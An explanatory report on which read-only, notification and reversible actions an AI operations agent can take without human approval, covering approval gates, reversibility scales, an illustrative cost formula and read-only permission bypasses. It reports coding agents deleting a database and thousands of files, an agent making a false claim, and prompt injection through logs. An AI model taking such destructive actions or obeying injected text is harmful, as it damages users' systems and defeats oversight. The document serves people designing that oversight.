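# Read-only, notification and reversible actions that an AI operations agent can safely take on its own

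## What does an AI operations agent do, and why let it act without asking?

An AI operations agent is a language model with tools that monitors, investigates or repairs running software. Vendors often sell such agents as an "AI SRE", after site reliability engineering, the discipline Google set up more than two decades ago to keep its large services running. The agent takes on part of the work that engineers have long done by hand when a service fails, which is to notice the failure, find its cause and stop the harm to users. Anyone who runs an agent has to decide which steps need a person's approval first and which it may take without approval, as unattended actions.

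### On-call work and the course of an incident

An on-call engineer is responsible for a service during a shift, often at night, and gets a phone alert when something breaks. *Being On-Call*, a chapter in Google's book on reliability, gives typical response times of five minutes for user-facing services and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. The first figure is so short because availability targets can leave little room for downtime. Companies commonly set a service-level objective (SLO) for each service, such as being available 99.99% of the time. A quarter has about 130,000 minutes, so that target allows roughly 13 minutes of downtime. An engineer who takes five minutes to start work on an outage has already used more than a third of that.

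Incidents run through fairly regular stages. First, monitoring software raises an alert. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to alert on what customers experience rather than on the system's internal behaviour, so the first message typically reports that a service is failing but not why. An engineer then investigates and applies the first plausible remedy. This step, called mitigation, ends the harm to users, whether or not anyone yet understands the fault. Ramón Medrano Llamas, a reliability engineer at Google, argues in the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria* that engineers have to stop the damage to users first, and analyse and fix the root cause later. The last stage is a written review, the postmortem. In larger incidents, a separate communications lead keeps users and managers informed so that the people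 doing the repair can get on with it.

Google estimates that one incident takes six hours on average, from diagnosis to postmortem and bug fixes, so a twelve-hour shift should have no more than two.

### A checkout service at 3 a.m.

The running example in this report is the checkout service of an online shop. It runs on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and replaces programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which holds one or more containers. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. Checkout has ten identical pods, called replicas, and a load balancer distributes customers' requests among them. The pods keep their data in a database. A cache in front of the database stores recent answers for fast access, so the database doesn't have to compute them again.

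At 3 a.m., one of the ten pods is leaking memory, which means its program keeps allocating memory without releasing it. The pod has become so slow that its requests fail. Kubernetes automatically restarts containers that crash, but this pod's container hasn't crashed, so Kubernetes doesn't restart it. The load balancer still sends the pod a tenth of the traffic, so about one checkout request in ten returns an error.

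The engineer can start with metrics, which are numbers recorded over time. Here they show an error rate near 10% and one pod whose memory use has climbed since midnight. Logs are the lines of text that programs write as they run, and that pod's logs are full of failed memory requests. A trace records a single request's path through every service that handles it, and the traces of the failed requests show that they all passed through the same pod. A runbook, which Google's engineers call a playbook, contains written instructions for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of fault. The recommended steps in the shop's runbook are to restart the pod and file a bug.

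The same symptom can have a different cause. Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, gives an example in which a checkout service slows down at 03:42 because a new version of the inventory service, deployed at 03:37, cut a timeout from 800 to 200. Restarting the checkout pods would not help customers. An agent that knows only to restart checkout when it is slow would get this case wrong, which is why most of an agent's work is investigation.

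### How the agent works, and where a person can stop it

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A program around it supplies its input, looks for requests in its output, and carries them out. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes the resulting loop. The agent receives a goal. It then reasons over its context (all the text in the model's current input), selects a tool and its arguments, and observes the result, repeating these steps until it decides that it has met the goal. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as one that lists a service's pods, fetches the last two hundred log lines, or restarts a pod. Many agents find and call their tools through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

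In the checkout incident, the context starts with the text of the alert. The model requests the status of the pods, and the program adds ten lines to the context, one of which shows a pod at 97% of its memory limit. The model then requests that pod's logs, a list of recent releases, which shows none since Tuesday, and a runbook search for "checkout memory". On the fifth pass, it requests a restart.

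With an approval gate, the surrounding program shows the engineer the requested restart and runs it only if the engineer approves. If the engineer refuses, the program returns the refusal to the model as text and the loop continues, perhaps with a different proposal. In Google's podcast, Swapnil Haria, a software engineer who builds such agents, describes an agent that asks for approval before making a change. The engineer chooses yes or no, and in some cases can first ask for more of the reasoning.

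The gate that permits or blocks an agent's actions has to be outside the model. An instruction to ask before restarting anything is only text in the model's context, and the model may fail to follow it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for networks and operations, says that the agent proposes, "while the surrounding system decides what is permitted and when". *AOI* (2026) builds this division into the agent's structure. Its Observer component directs a Probe that can only read and an Executor whose changes have to pass a gate.

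### What changes when a model picks the action

Software restarted other software long before language models could. Google's history of its own automation describes moving the database behind its advertising products onto Borg, its system for scheduling programs across clusters. A trial in late 2008 succeeded but exposed a problem. Borg automatically set up tasks and restarted broken ones, but it also moved tasks between machines as often as once or twice a week, and each move of a main database meant switching over to another copy. The switch took 30 to 90 minutes by hand. It had to take no more than 30 seconds, which was too fast for any procedure involving a person. In 2009 the team finished a program called Decider, which made the move to Borg possible by completing the switch in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, without anyone approving each one. The history includes a scornful description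 of the alternative, in which a person would occasionally press a button labelled "Allow system to continue to run".

It also describes the damage such programs can do. Engineers had set up a very large cluster of Bigtable, Google's storage system, to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine held no data and was safe to wipe, and it wiped the whole cluster at once. Automation was therefore making fast, unattended mistakes before AI agents existed, and one bad assumption in a plain script is enough to cause them.

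An engineer can read Decider's code and list in advance everything it might do. This isn't possible with an agent because, as Podala Narasimha points out, its behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and all the content that enters the context. Some of that content comes from strangers. For example, text that a customer types into a form can end up in an error log, and the model may then follow it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Engineers can still list the agent's tools in advance, so most limits on an agent apply to its tools.

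A shop that already knows about its memory leak does not need a model to deal with it. A fixed rule could restart any checkout pod above 95% of its memory limit, and it would behave the same way every time. *AI in SRE*, a short article by Malesevic and Heiser on Google's agents, adopts the principle that conventional automation can stay where it works or would be easy to build. The agent is for problems that nobody has written a rule for.

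### Four groups of actions

The actions the agent can take with its tools fall into four groups, according to the lasting effects they have.

| Group | In the checkout incident | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Get the pod's status; query metrics; read logs and traces; list recent releases; search runbooks and past incidents | The system should be as it was |
| Telling people | Add a note to the ticket; post in the team's chat; wake the database team; update the public status page | The system is as it was, but people now believe or do something different |
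| Changes that can be put right | Restart the pod; take it out of the load balancer; add two more pods; clear the cache; roll back a release | The system is different, and a known further step, or a short wait, brings it back to health |
| Changes that cannot be put right | Delete the orders database; erase the only backup | Something is gone for good |

Restarting the pod belongs in the third group, reversible actions, even though a restart can't be undone. A fresh copy takes over the work, and the agent can repeat the restart if it goes wrong. Clearing a cache can't be undone either, but the cache fills up again, which puts extra load on the database. The next section covers what exactly counts as reversible. The survey of network and operations agents similarly separates low-risk changes, which have well-tested ways to undo them, from high-risk ones, which include permanent configuration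 edits and schema migrations (changes to the structure of a database's tables).

The table sorts actions by name, which is only a first approximation because the state of the system can move an action from one group to another. Wiping a storage cluster seems to belong clearly in the fourth group, but Google recovered its Bigtable data because it had several up-to-date copies elsewhere. Deleting files from a software project is ordinarily harmless because the version-control system Git keeps their history, but TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a developer who reported losing 48,218 files with no way to recover them. According to the developer's Reddit post, since deleted and never independently confirmed, the coding agent Claude Code wrote its own cleanup script, which also removed the folders where Git stored that history.

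The risk of an action also depends on when it is taken. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's reliability engineering team, gives the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of machines out of the load balancer so that others take over its traffic. This may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk when the region is at its busiest.

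### The cost of asking and the cost of not asking

If an agent needs approval for every action, the first problem is delay. In Google's podcast, Haria estimates that an engineer typically needs three or four minutes to reach the desk after an alert. By then, an agent that is free to read has done the routine checks and may be able to report that it has ruled out sixteen possible causes. If each check needed approval, the agent would have done nothing by the time the engineer arrived, and the engineer would face at least sixteen prompts.

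The harm from waiting for approval depends on how much of the service is down. If the shop measures availability by requests, one bad pod in ten uses up the quarterly downtime allowance a tenth as fast as a full outage, so a four-minute wait uses 24 seconds of the 13 minutes allowed. Restarting that pod without asking is therefore useful more for letting an engineer sleep than for preventing lost sales, unless the other nine pods begin to leak too. In a full outage, the same wait uses nearly a third of the allowance. But the remedies for a full outage, such as switching databases or moving all traffic to another region, also have the largest blast radius, meaning that a mistake can affect more of the system and more users than other actions would. Because more urgent actions tend to be more dangerous, speed alone cannot determine which ones should need approval.

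The second problem with asking for approval is that it wears down the reviewer's attention. Google's chapter on on-call work warns that hourly low-priority alerts tire engineers until they treat serious ones with less care than they need. Stress also pushes people towards quick, habitual responses, such as assuming that an alert firing for the fourth time in a week has the same cause as before. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect people who review code line by line to start rubber-stamping it once AI multiplies its volume. Neither source measured how people answer an agent's approval prompts, but a tired engineer who gets many of them in one night would probably respond in similar ways.

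With no approval gate at all, an agent can do serious damage before anyone can step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The deletion of the 48,218 files reportedly took 103 seconds. Both were coding agents, not operations agents, but the times are relevant to operations too, since an engineer three minutes from the desk would have arrived too late to stop either deletion. Llamas has a similar worry about scale. He says an agent that decides to drain every data centre at once will go ahead and do it, and production has no sandbox to contain the result.

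Most companies have so far been cautious about letting agents act on their own. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) finds that most repair pipelines still depend on manual approval or narrow rules. It argues that models can already propose plausible repairs, and that the bottleneck is judging whether a repair is safe enough to execute. In its design, the agent can choose to carry out a repair, gather more evidence, hand over to a person or deliberately do nothing.

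Google has begun to relax its requirement for human approval. The agents that Haria described in the podcast could not change production without a person's permission. The white paper describes a newer agent, AI Operator, that needs approval for critical operations but mitigates minor incidents on its own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run across thousands of incidents. They give no figure for how often an unattended mitigation was wrong, and in one of the two runs they show as illustrations, the agent misdiagnosed the problem and left the fault in place.

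## What makes an action safe enough to take without approval?

Engineers may call an action safe because it only reads data, because repeating it does no damage, or because somebody can undo it. These properties are separate, and the rules for unattended actions have to distinguish them. Deleting a database twice is no worse than deleting it once, but nobody can undo the deletion without a backup. Adding two pods is easy to undo, but an agent that repeats the request by mistake adds four.

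### Safe and idempotent requests

Two of the definitions come from HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to send requests to servers and that Kubernetes and most cloud services also use to receive commands. Each request includes a method, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it. The HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. Asking Kubernetes for the status of the ten checkout pods is a GET request and is safe in this sense.

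The definition covers what the client asked for, but the server may do more. Most servers log every request, and Fielding counts this as safe even though the log might eventually fill the disk and bring the server down. The label exists so that automated programs, such as search-engine crawlers, can fetch pages without causing damage, which works only if the people who build servers respect it. Web editing software often puts commands into addresses, as in "page?do=delete", so fetching the address could delete the page. The standard requires the owner to disable such commands for safe methods, because otherwise a crawler that follows every link will trigger them. An operations agent that calls a tool with a harmless name likewise relies on the tool's builder to make sure the tool is harmless.

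A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, marks GET as safe and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent but not safe. Idempotence is useful when a connection drops before the reply arrives, because the sender can't tell whether the server did the work. If the agent asks for two more checkout pods, hears nothing back and asks again, checkout may go from ten pods to fourteen. It could repeat a request for a total of twelve pods without overshooting. Fielding advises clients not to retry a non-idempotent method automatically unless they know that the particular request is idempotent or can detect that the server never applied the original.

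### Undoing, making good and repeating

An action is reversible if it has a known inverse that the agent itself can carry out. For example, removing two pods is the inverse of adding two.

An action is compensable if it can't be undone exactly but a further step can make up for it with bounded loss. The idea comes from database research. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction, which would otherwise hold up shorter ones, into a sequence of smaller transactions called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between these steps. If the saga stops partway, some steps have already taken effect and other users may have relied on them, so the database can't simply restore its earlier state. Instead, it runs compensating transactions to "amend a partial execution".

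In the online shop, an agent might rerun a stalled payment job and charge forty customers twice. Refunds return the money, but the customers have seen the charge and a few may have gone overdrawn. The rerun is compensable only if the shop accepts a refund as good enough and can cap the total cost of the episode.

A restartable action, such as restarting a pod, has no inverse, but the agent can safely repeat it. Restartable actions are idempotent, but some idempotent actions, such as deleting a database, aren't restartable in this sense because repeating them doesn't repair anything.

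### Four effect types

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a repair system for services on Kubernetes that builds in these distinctions. Its agents propose plans drawn from a set of seven permitted actions, but they cannot send commands to the cluster. A small trusted program, the microkernel, checks each plan and carries it out. Every action has an effect type, which determines how the microkernel recovers if the action fails or the plan stops partway.

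| Effect type | How the microkernel recovers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Runs the action again | Restart a pod or service |
| Reversible | Applies a built-in inverse | Add or remove pods; limit the rate of requests; cut off an unstable dependency; return traffic to a service |
| Compensatable (his term for compensable) | Runs a repair step that came with the plan | Drain traffic from a service; roll back a configuration |
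| Irreversible | Cannot recover, so it blocks the action unless an operator authorises it separately | None of the seven; dropping a database table would be one |

Draining a service can be undone by returning the traffic, but Bindschaedler classes draining as compensatable because the plan has to include the step that returns the traffic. By contrast, the microkernel can derive the step that removes three pods it has just added. If a compensating step fails, the microkernel records the failure and alerts the operators, but doesn't try to compensate for it.

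Bindschaedler warns that an action's effect type does not make it safe in context, since a reversible action can still cause harm before it is reversed. For example, an agent might decide that the checkout service has too many pods and remove five of the ten just before the evening rush. Adding five pods restores the cluster's size but does not help customers whose orders failed in the meantime.

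### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale for rating any tool an agent might call and a policy for each level.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
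| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

A person can still order an R4 action. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested is slightly more cautious than this table. By default, it asks for approval for anything rated R2 or higher, while the agent's existing permission rules still apply to R0 and R1, so an R0 rating alone does not authorize a call. An unknown tool counts as R4 unless a trusted source has labelled it. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one.

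R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Suppose the agent protects a struggling database by halving the rate at which checkout accepts orders. First, the old rate must be recorded in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. Second, the agent must have the authority to restore the old rate without anyone's help. It would lack that authority if the shop let it tighten limits but required an engineer to loosen them. Third, no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might satisfy the first condition without satisfying the other two.

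The requirement about outsiders is the hardest to meet in operations. Bindschaedler lists rate limits as reversible because the microkernel can remove them. On a strict reading of Waghmare and Sufi, a rate limit stops being restorable once it makes checkout turn away a customer. Most repairs to a live service would fail this test, since they are meant to change what customers get.

The schemes can also differ on restarts. A restart is the basic repair in Bindschaedler's system, while Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3, which always requires approval. Restarting the only pod of a service would clearly be R3. Restarting one checkout pod in ten is harder to classify, because it removes some capacity while the service stays up. Messages to outsiders are R4 whenever delivery is the purpose of the call, even if the sender can later delete them, so a post on the shop's public status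 page would be R4.

### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They rated 62.1% of the tools R0, 5.8% restorable, 3.4% compensable, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. Among tools that change anything, more than half were irreversible. If these proportions are roughly right, a team could quickly set rules for most tools by allowing reads and blocking irreversible calls, then focus on the small group in between. But the collection extends well beyond operations to browser, payment and code-hosting tools, so the proportions might be quite different for an operations agent's tools.

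The ratings are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, and the human check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and left two undecided because he lacked evidence about how they worked. He gave the first nine ratings interactively, with explanations, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the other 139. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Nobody outside the project supplied a second set of ratings, and the paper does not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

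The disagreements were concentrated in the middle of the scale. Sufi confirmed the draft rating for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but for only one of 31 R1 tools. He moved the other 30 to classes in which the agent has to ask for approval. In total, 36 of the 65 tools that the draft would have let an agent use without approval now required it. The reasons included different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. Some of the AI's suggestions were plainly wrong, such as an R0 rating for a browser search tool that could also write its results to a file.

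Two passes over the same set of tools, both with AI help, agreed on almost none of those that belong in R1, the class that lets an agent change something and report it afterwards. One reviewer who mostly approved an AI's proposals can't establish which set of ratings is right. A company that wants to allow such changes would need to test the undo in its own systems. After trying recovery on files, Git repositories and databases, Waghmare and Sufi similarly argue that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

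### Why a working undo is not enough

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI in software security, sets limits on automation based on five properties of an action: how severe the harm would be, whether and how fast someone can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs for review, whether an independent check of the result exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. It ranks reversibility first because undoing an error limits the harm, though how much harm remains depends on the other circumstances.

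Whether an action is safe enough to take without approval depends largely on its blast radius, or how much of the system it could disrupt. Bindschaedler used request traces from the Chinese company Alibaba to measure how many services would be affected by restarting a single service. The median was eight, but in 1% of cases it was about 59 or more, and the maximum was 177. The most connected service had 74 others calling it. These restarts all have the same name and effect type, even though their reach varies this widely. The figures are for restarting whole services, so replacing one pod of ten should disturb far less.

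A fixed list of services that are safe to restart would also go out of date, because calls between services change as engineers shift traffic or switch features on for some users. Bindschaedler's system therefore recalculates the connections from recent traces. It can miss some, because companies often record only a sample of requests. With half the traces, the system found only 46% of the connections. A service that looks isolated may therefore have callers that are missing from the traces.

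Harm also grows with the time it takes someone to notice it. Bindschaedler's experiments counted an action as harmful if a service's error rate or slowest response times got more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, compared with the minute before the agent acted. Measurement started after a five-second allowance for ordinary disruption. An alarm built on this definition would catch a botched restart quickly, but it would miss a change that made checkout 8% slower for a month, or one that wrote wrong prices into the database without causing errors.

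An action can also become impossible to undo if a mistake is discovered too late. *L3M*, a system built at Amazon for running agents, saves a file's old contents before an agent overwrites it, but routine clean-up may remove these copies after a retention window (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). The system also can't take back anything that has left the machine, such as a request to an outside website.

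Eisenach and colleagues nevertheless let an agent take some irreversible actions without review. The agent may publish code, which nobody can fully recall, to shared repositories that a person has named in advance, without needing approval each time. The researchers describe the category of actions allowed without review as a guide to where review effort goes, and do not claim that these actions are harmless. Their policy is more permissive than Waghmare and Sufi's, which would stop every irreversible call, and it depends heavily on how carefully the person set the limits.

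The state of the system can change between the decision and the action. Suppose the agent plans to restart one checkout pod while the other nine are healthy, and four of those fail before the restart begins. Bindschaedler's plans can include preconditions, which the microkernel checks just before execution, so the plan could require all nine to be healthy and stop if only five are. Actions a person has approved need the same check, because an engineer who takes ten minutes to approve a restart is approving a plan based on old information.

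Bindschaedler's simulation gives some idea of how much circumstances affect an action's safety. Agents limited to seven permitted actions, none of them irreversible, still caused harm in 24% of incidents. When a second agent reviewed their plans, this fell to 4%. The simulation used deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how damage spreads.

### Weighing delay against damage

The comparison below weighs the delay from an approval gate against the mistakes that a reviewer stops. It is an illustration with invented figures and does not come from any published study. It uses these quantities:

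- p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- d is what the incident costs per minute.
- w is the delay for approval, in minutes.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
- h is the harm that a wrong action does per minute.
- t is the number of minutes until someone undoes it, including the time to notice.
- r is the harm that the undo leaves behind.

If the action is right, which has probability 1 − p, waiting prolongs the incident by w minutes. The expected cost of asking is therefore (1 − p) · d · w. If the action is wrong, it does harm of h · t before the undo and leaves r afterwards. Asking prevents that harm only when the reviewer catches the error, so the expected saving is p · q · (h · t + r). The agent should act alone when the cost of asking exceeds the saving:

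(1 − p) · d · w > p · q · (h · t + r)

Suppose an agent's action is wrong one time in ten and a reviewer catches half of the errors. The incident costs $100 a minute, and approval takes ten minutes. A wrong action does $200 of harm a minute until someone undoes it after five minutes, and it causes no lasting harm. Asking for approval then costs $900 on average and saves $50, so the agent should act without asking. If a wrong action also leaves $100,000 of harm after it is undone, such as from lost orders, asking still costs $900 but saves $5,050, so the agent should wait for approval. Smaller changes to these numbers can also reverse the answer.

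| What changes from the first case | Asking costs | Asking saves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $900 | $50 | Act alone |
| The undo leaves $100,000 of harm | $900 | $5,050 | Ask |
| Nobody undoes a wrong action for two hours | $900 | $1,200 | Ask |
| An engineer is at the desk and answers in 30 seconds | $45 | $50 | Ask, narrowly |
| The reviewer approves everything | $900 | $0 | Act alone |

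The more harm that remains after an action is undone, the more accurate the agent has to be. If no harm remains and the other figures are unchanged, acting alone is better until the agent is wrong two times in three. If $100,000 of harm remains, the agent has to be wrong less than 2% of the time. An agent with a mediocre record could therefore be accurate enough to restart a pod but far too inaccurate to repair a table of orders.

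*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule: the agent asks for approval if its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the action would exceed a spending limit. This rule ignores the harm caused by waiting, so it would treat a full outage the same as a quiet night. However, it is much easier to enforce and needs fewer estimates. An operations team could combine the two approaches by weighing the harm of acting against the harm of waiting in advance for each kind of action, then writing fixed rules from the results. Having the agent estimate p during an incident would be a mistake, because a model that has misread the fault is likely to be overconfident in its repair too.

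### What the comparison leaves out

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. If the reviewer approves everything, asking prevents no harm, so the formula favours acting alone even when a wrong action would leave $100,000 of harm. The sensible response is to fix the review or take the tool away from the agent. The formula also compares only acting alone and asking for approval, leaving out options such as gathering more evidence, trying a smaller repair or doing nothing.

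The reviewer's reliability, q, also varies, because frequent prompts cause fatigue, which lowers it. To keep prompts rare, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones automatically, so that a person reviews only the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming is rational when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. It cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

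A company can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving reviewers harmless but materially wrong proposals, blocking the actions before they can take effect, and counting how many of the proposals the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the agent is in practice acting alone, even if its settings require approval.

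No similar test is available for p in every situation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of network and operations agents, finds comparatively strong published evidence on agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence on agents that change configurations or carry out repairs, where the risk is greatest.

The illustration also treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which errors spread because unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed ones, so each action's expected harm rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. When that harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review, the recommended review rate is about a fifth of actions, and when it starts at 0.8 of the cost, the rate is almost all of them. The figures depend on assumed parameters, but they suggest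 that the total risk of ten separately justified permissions can exceed the sum of their individual risks. The model counts the reviewer's effort but omits the harm from an outage that continues during the review.

Supervision is also ongoing. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) starts with a coding agent that tried to read a file at the wrong location and later made a false claim about the project's setup. After the first mistake, the supervisor has to decide whether to take over, check later claims more closely or let the agent carry on, and then when to give control back. In the shop, one failed restart should raise the estimate of p for the agent's next proposal in the same incident.

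Expected cost can be misleading when a possible loss is large enough. A 5% chance of losing $100,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5,000. A big retailer could treat the two alike, but a small shop might not survive losing $100,000, so it has reason to forbid some actions however favourable their average outcome looks.

Finally, p only accounts for mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's interference. An attacker who can plant text in a log can try to cause an error when it would do the most damage. Bindschaedler's system assumes that the agent can make mistakes, but leaves prompt injection to other defences. If an agent reads text written by strangers, its good record in ordinary incidents is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under attack.

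## Can reading logs, metrics and cluster state do harm?

Reading is most of what an operations agent does, and it falls in R0, the class that Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent use freely. A read can still do harm in four ways. The permission behind it may allow more than reading, the query may overload a system that is already under strain, the results may contain private data, and text in the results may mislead the agent.

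### What a read-only grant allows

In Kubernetes, a permission combines a verb with a kind of object. The three verbs for reading are get, which fetches one named object; list, which fetches all objects of a kind; and watch, which keeps the connection open and reports each later change. An administrator writes the allowed combinations into a role, creates a service account (an identity for a program), and links the two with a binding.

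Kubernetes has a built-in role called view, which gives read-only access to most objects in a namespace, a named section of the cluster. The role covers pods and their logs but excludes secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. A program that can read secrets can use the credentials in them, including those of more powerful service accounts, and so may gain the ability to change things. The exclusion doesn't protect a database password that someone has typed directly into a pod's settings, where any program with the view role can read it.

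Suppose the agent needs to check the status of the ten checkout pods. The model writes a request for the tool that lists pods, and the program around the model turns it into a GET request to the cluster's API server, which all people and programs must go through to query or change the cluster. The request includes a token that identifies the agent's service account. The API server checks the token, then looks for a binding that lets this account list pods in the shop's namespace. If it finds none, it refuses the request, and the model gets the refusal as text.

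When the API server handles a status request, it looks up the pods' recorded status instead of contacting them. The kubelet, which runs on every machine in the cluster, regularly reports the status of that machine's pods, so the answer may be a few seconds old. For a pod's logs, the API server passes the request to the kubelet, which reads them from the machine's disk. The tool shortens the reply to one line per pod, and the agent's program adds those lines to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. Unless the organization runs its own model, this sends the data to another company.

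Cloud providers have similar roles for resources outside the cluster. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* lists the roles that Microsoft's operations agent receives. At the Reader level, the agent can view resources, query logs and read metrics in the resource groups (named sets of cloud resources) that the customer selects. If the customer selects none, the agent has no access. It can restart a service only if an administrator lends it their permissions for that one operation.

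### When a read-only label is wrong

The Reader level in Azure also includes a role called Monitoring Contributor, which lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings. Closing an alert doesn't affect the checkout service, but it may remove the only signal that would have alerted an engineer to the problem. An administrator who chose the level for its name would have given the agent these permissions without noticing.

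The problem is subtler in databases. In SQL, the language for querying them, a query that starts with SELECT normally just returns rows, but it can also call a stored function that changes data. If a developer at the shop has written a function that archives old orders, a SELECT that calls it moves the orders. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't accept the first word of a query as proof that it only reads.

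Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that callers could bypass the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL databases. Anthropic had already deprecated the package, but it was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week. In another database server for agents, a check for the word SELECT failed to enforce read-only use, according to an advisory on the site of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre.

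The fault recurred in 2026 in a PostgreSQL server from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *CVE-2026-85787* (AWS, 2026) describes a bypass that allowed changes to data. *CVE-2026-87911* (AWS, 2026), published five days later, describes one that could reach the machine the database runs on. Version 1.1.7 of the package fixes the first bypass, and the second affects only versions before 1.1.7.

In all these cases, the read-only limit depended on the MCP server's own code. AWS recommends a stronger control: connecting through a database account that has only the privileges the agent needs. For reading, those are permission to connect and to select from named parts of the database. The database then rejects any write the server sends. Datadog Security Labs recommends both such an account and a patch to the server, because without the patch one caller could change connection settings that affect the next.

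Kubernetes had a similar gap. The kubelet serves metrics and logs but can also run commands inside containers, and a single permission, nodes/proxy, used to cover almost all of these functions. In January, *Kubernetes nodes/proxy GET → RCE* (Patel, 2026) described how the GET form of this permission, which many teams treat as read-only monitoring access, also lets its holder run commands in pods.

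The Kubernetes project (2026) made narrower permissions standard in version 1.36, released in April, so a monitoring tool can now have access to metrics only. Upgrading doesn't remove the danger, because any program that already has the broad permission, nodes/proxy, can still use it. Dozens of popular installation packages include nodes/proxy by default, so the shop would have to search its roles for it and replace each grant.

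A second way to limit the agent is to restrict its tools. The diagnosis system in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) can call only a fixed list of queries for cluster state, events, metrics, logs and traces, and it has no access to secrets. An agent with a general command line could attempt any command, and only its account's permissions would stop it.

### Load and cost

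The HTTP standard defines a safe request as one that neither changes the server nor puts an unusual burden on it. An agent can easily cause such a burden because a model cannot directly observe how much work a query creates.

Suppose the checkout pods together write 2,000 log lines a second, at 300 bytes each. A search of the last fifteen minutes covers 1.8 million lines, or about half a gigabyte. If the agent leaves out the time range and the tool defaults to thirty days, the search covers 5.2 billion lines, or about 1.6 terabytes. At half a cent per gigabyte, the short search costs a fraction of a cent and the long one about $8. Twenty long searches during an incident would cost about $160 and would also slow down the log system for the engineers who need it.

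List requests in Kubernetes grow in the same way. The API server does little work to return one pod, but it has to assemble and send thousands of records to list every pod in a cluster of 5,000. On a database, a badly chosen read competes with customers' orders for memory and disk access. In PostgreSQL, a long read can also delay a change to a table's structure, and later queries on that table then wait behind the change.

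Monitoring has caused a major outage this way without any AI agent. According to OpenAI's public report on its outage of 11 December 2024, a new telemetry service made every machine in the company's clusters send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API. Each request took more work to process in larger clusters, and the API servers in the largest ones became overloaded. ChatGPT and other services failed for hours. Engineers knew the cause early but struggled to remove the service because they needed the same API servers to do it.

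Operations agents could add load at an equally bad moment, because incidents trigger them. If a slow database sets off alerts in thirty services and each alert starts an agent that makes twenty queries, the agents make 600 queries about that database. The query limit has to apply to all the agents together, because each agent could stay within its own limit and the total would still be too high.

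*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes an execution budget for each level of autonomy, alongside the list of permitted tools. The tools should enforce this budget. For example, a log tool can require a time range, stop after a set number of seconds and return at most a few hundred lines. Kubernetes can return long lists in pages and reserve API server capacity for more important requests. The shop can also send the agent's SQL queries to a replica, a copy of the database that serves no customers.

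### Private data in logs

Programs write passwords and personal data to logs by accident. In May 2018, Twitter asked its more than 330 million users to consider changing their passwords after a bug stored passwords in readable form in an internal log. In the shop, a developer chasing a payment bug might log whole requests for a day, including names, addresses and login tokens, and forget to delete the lines.

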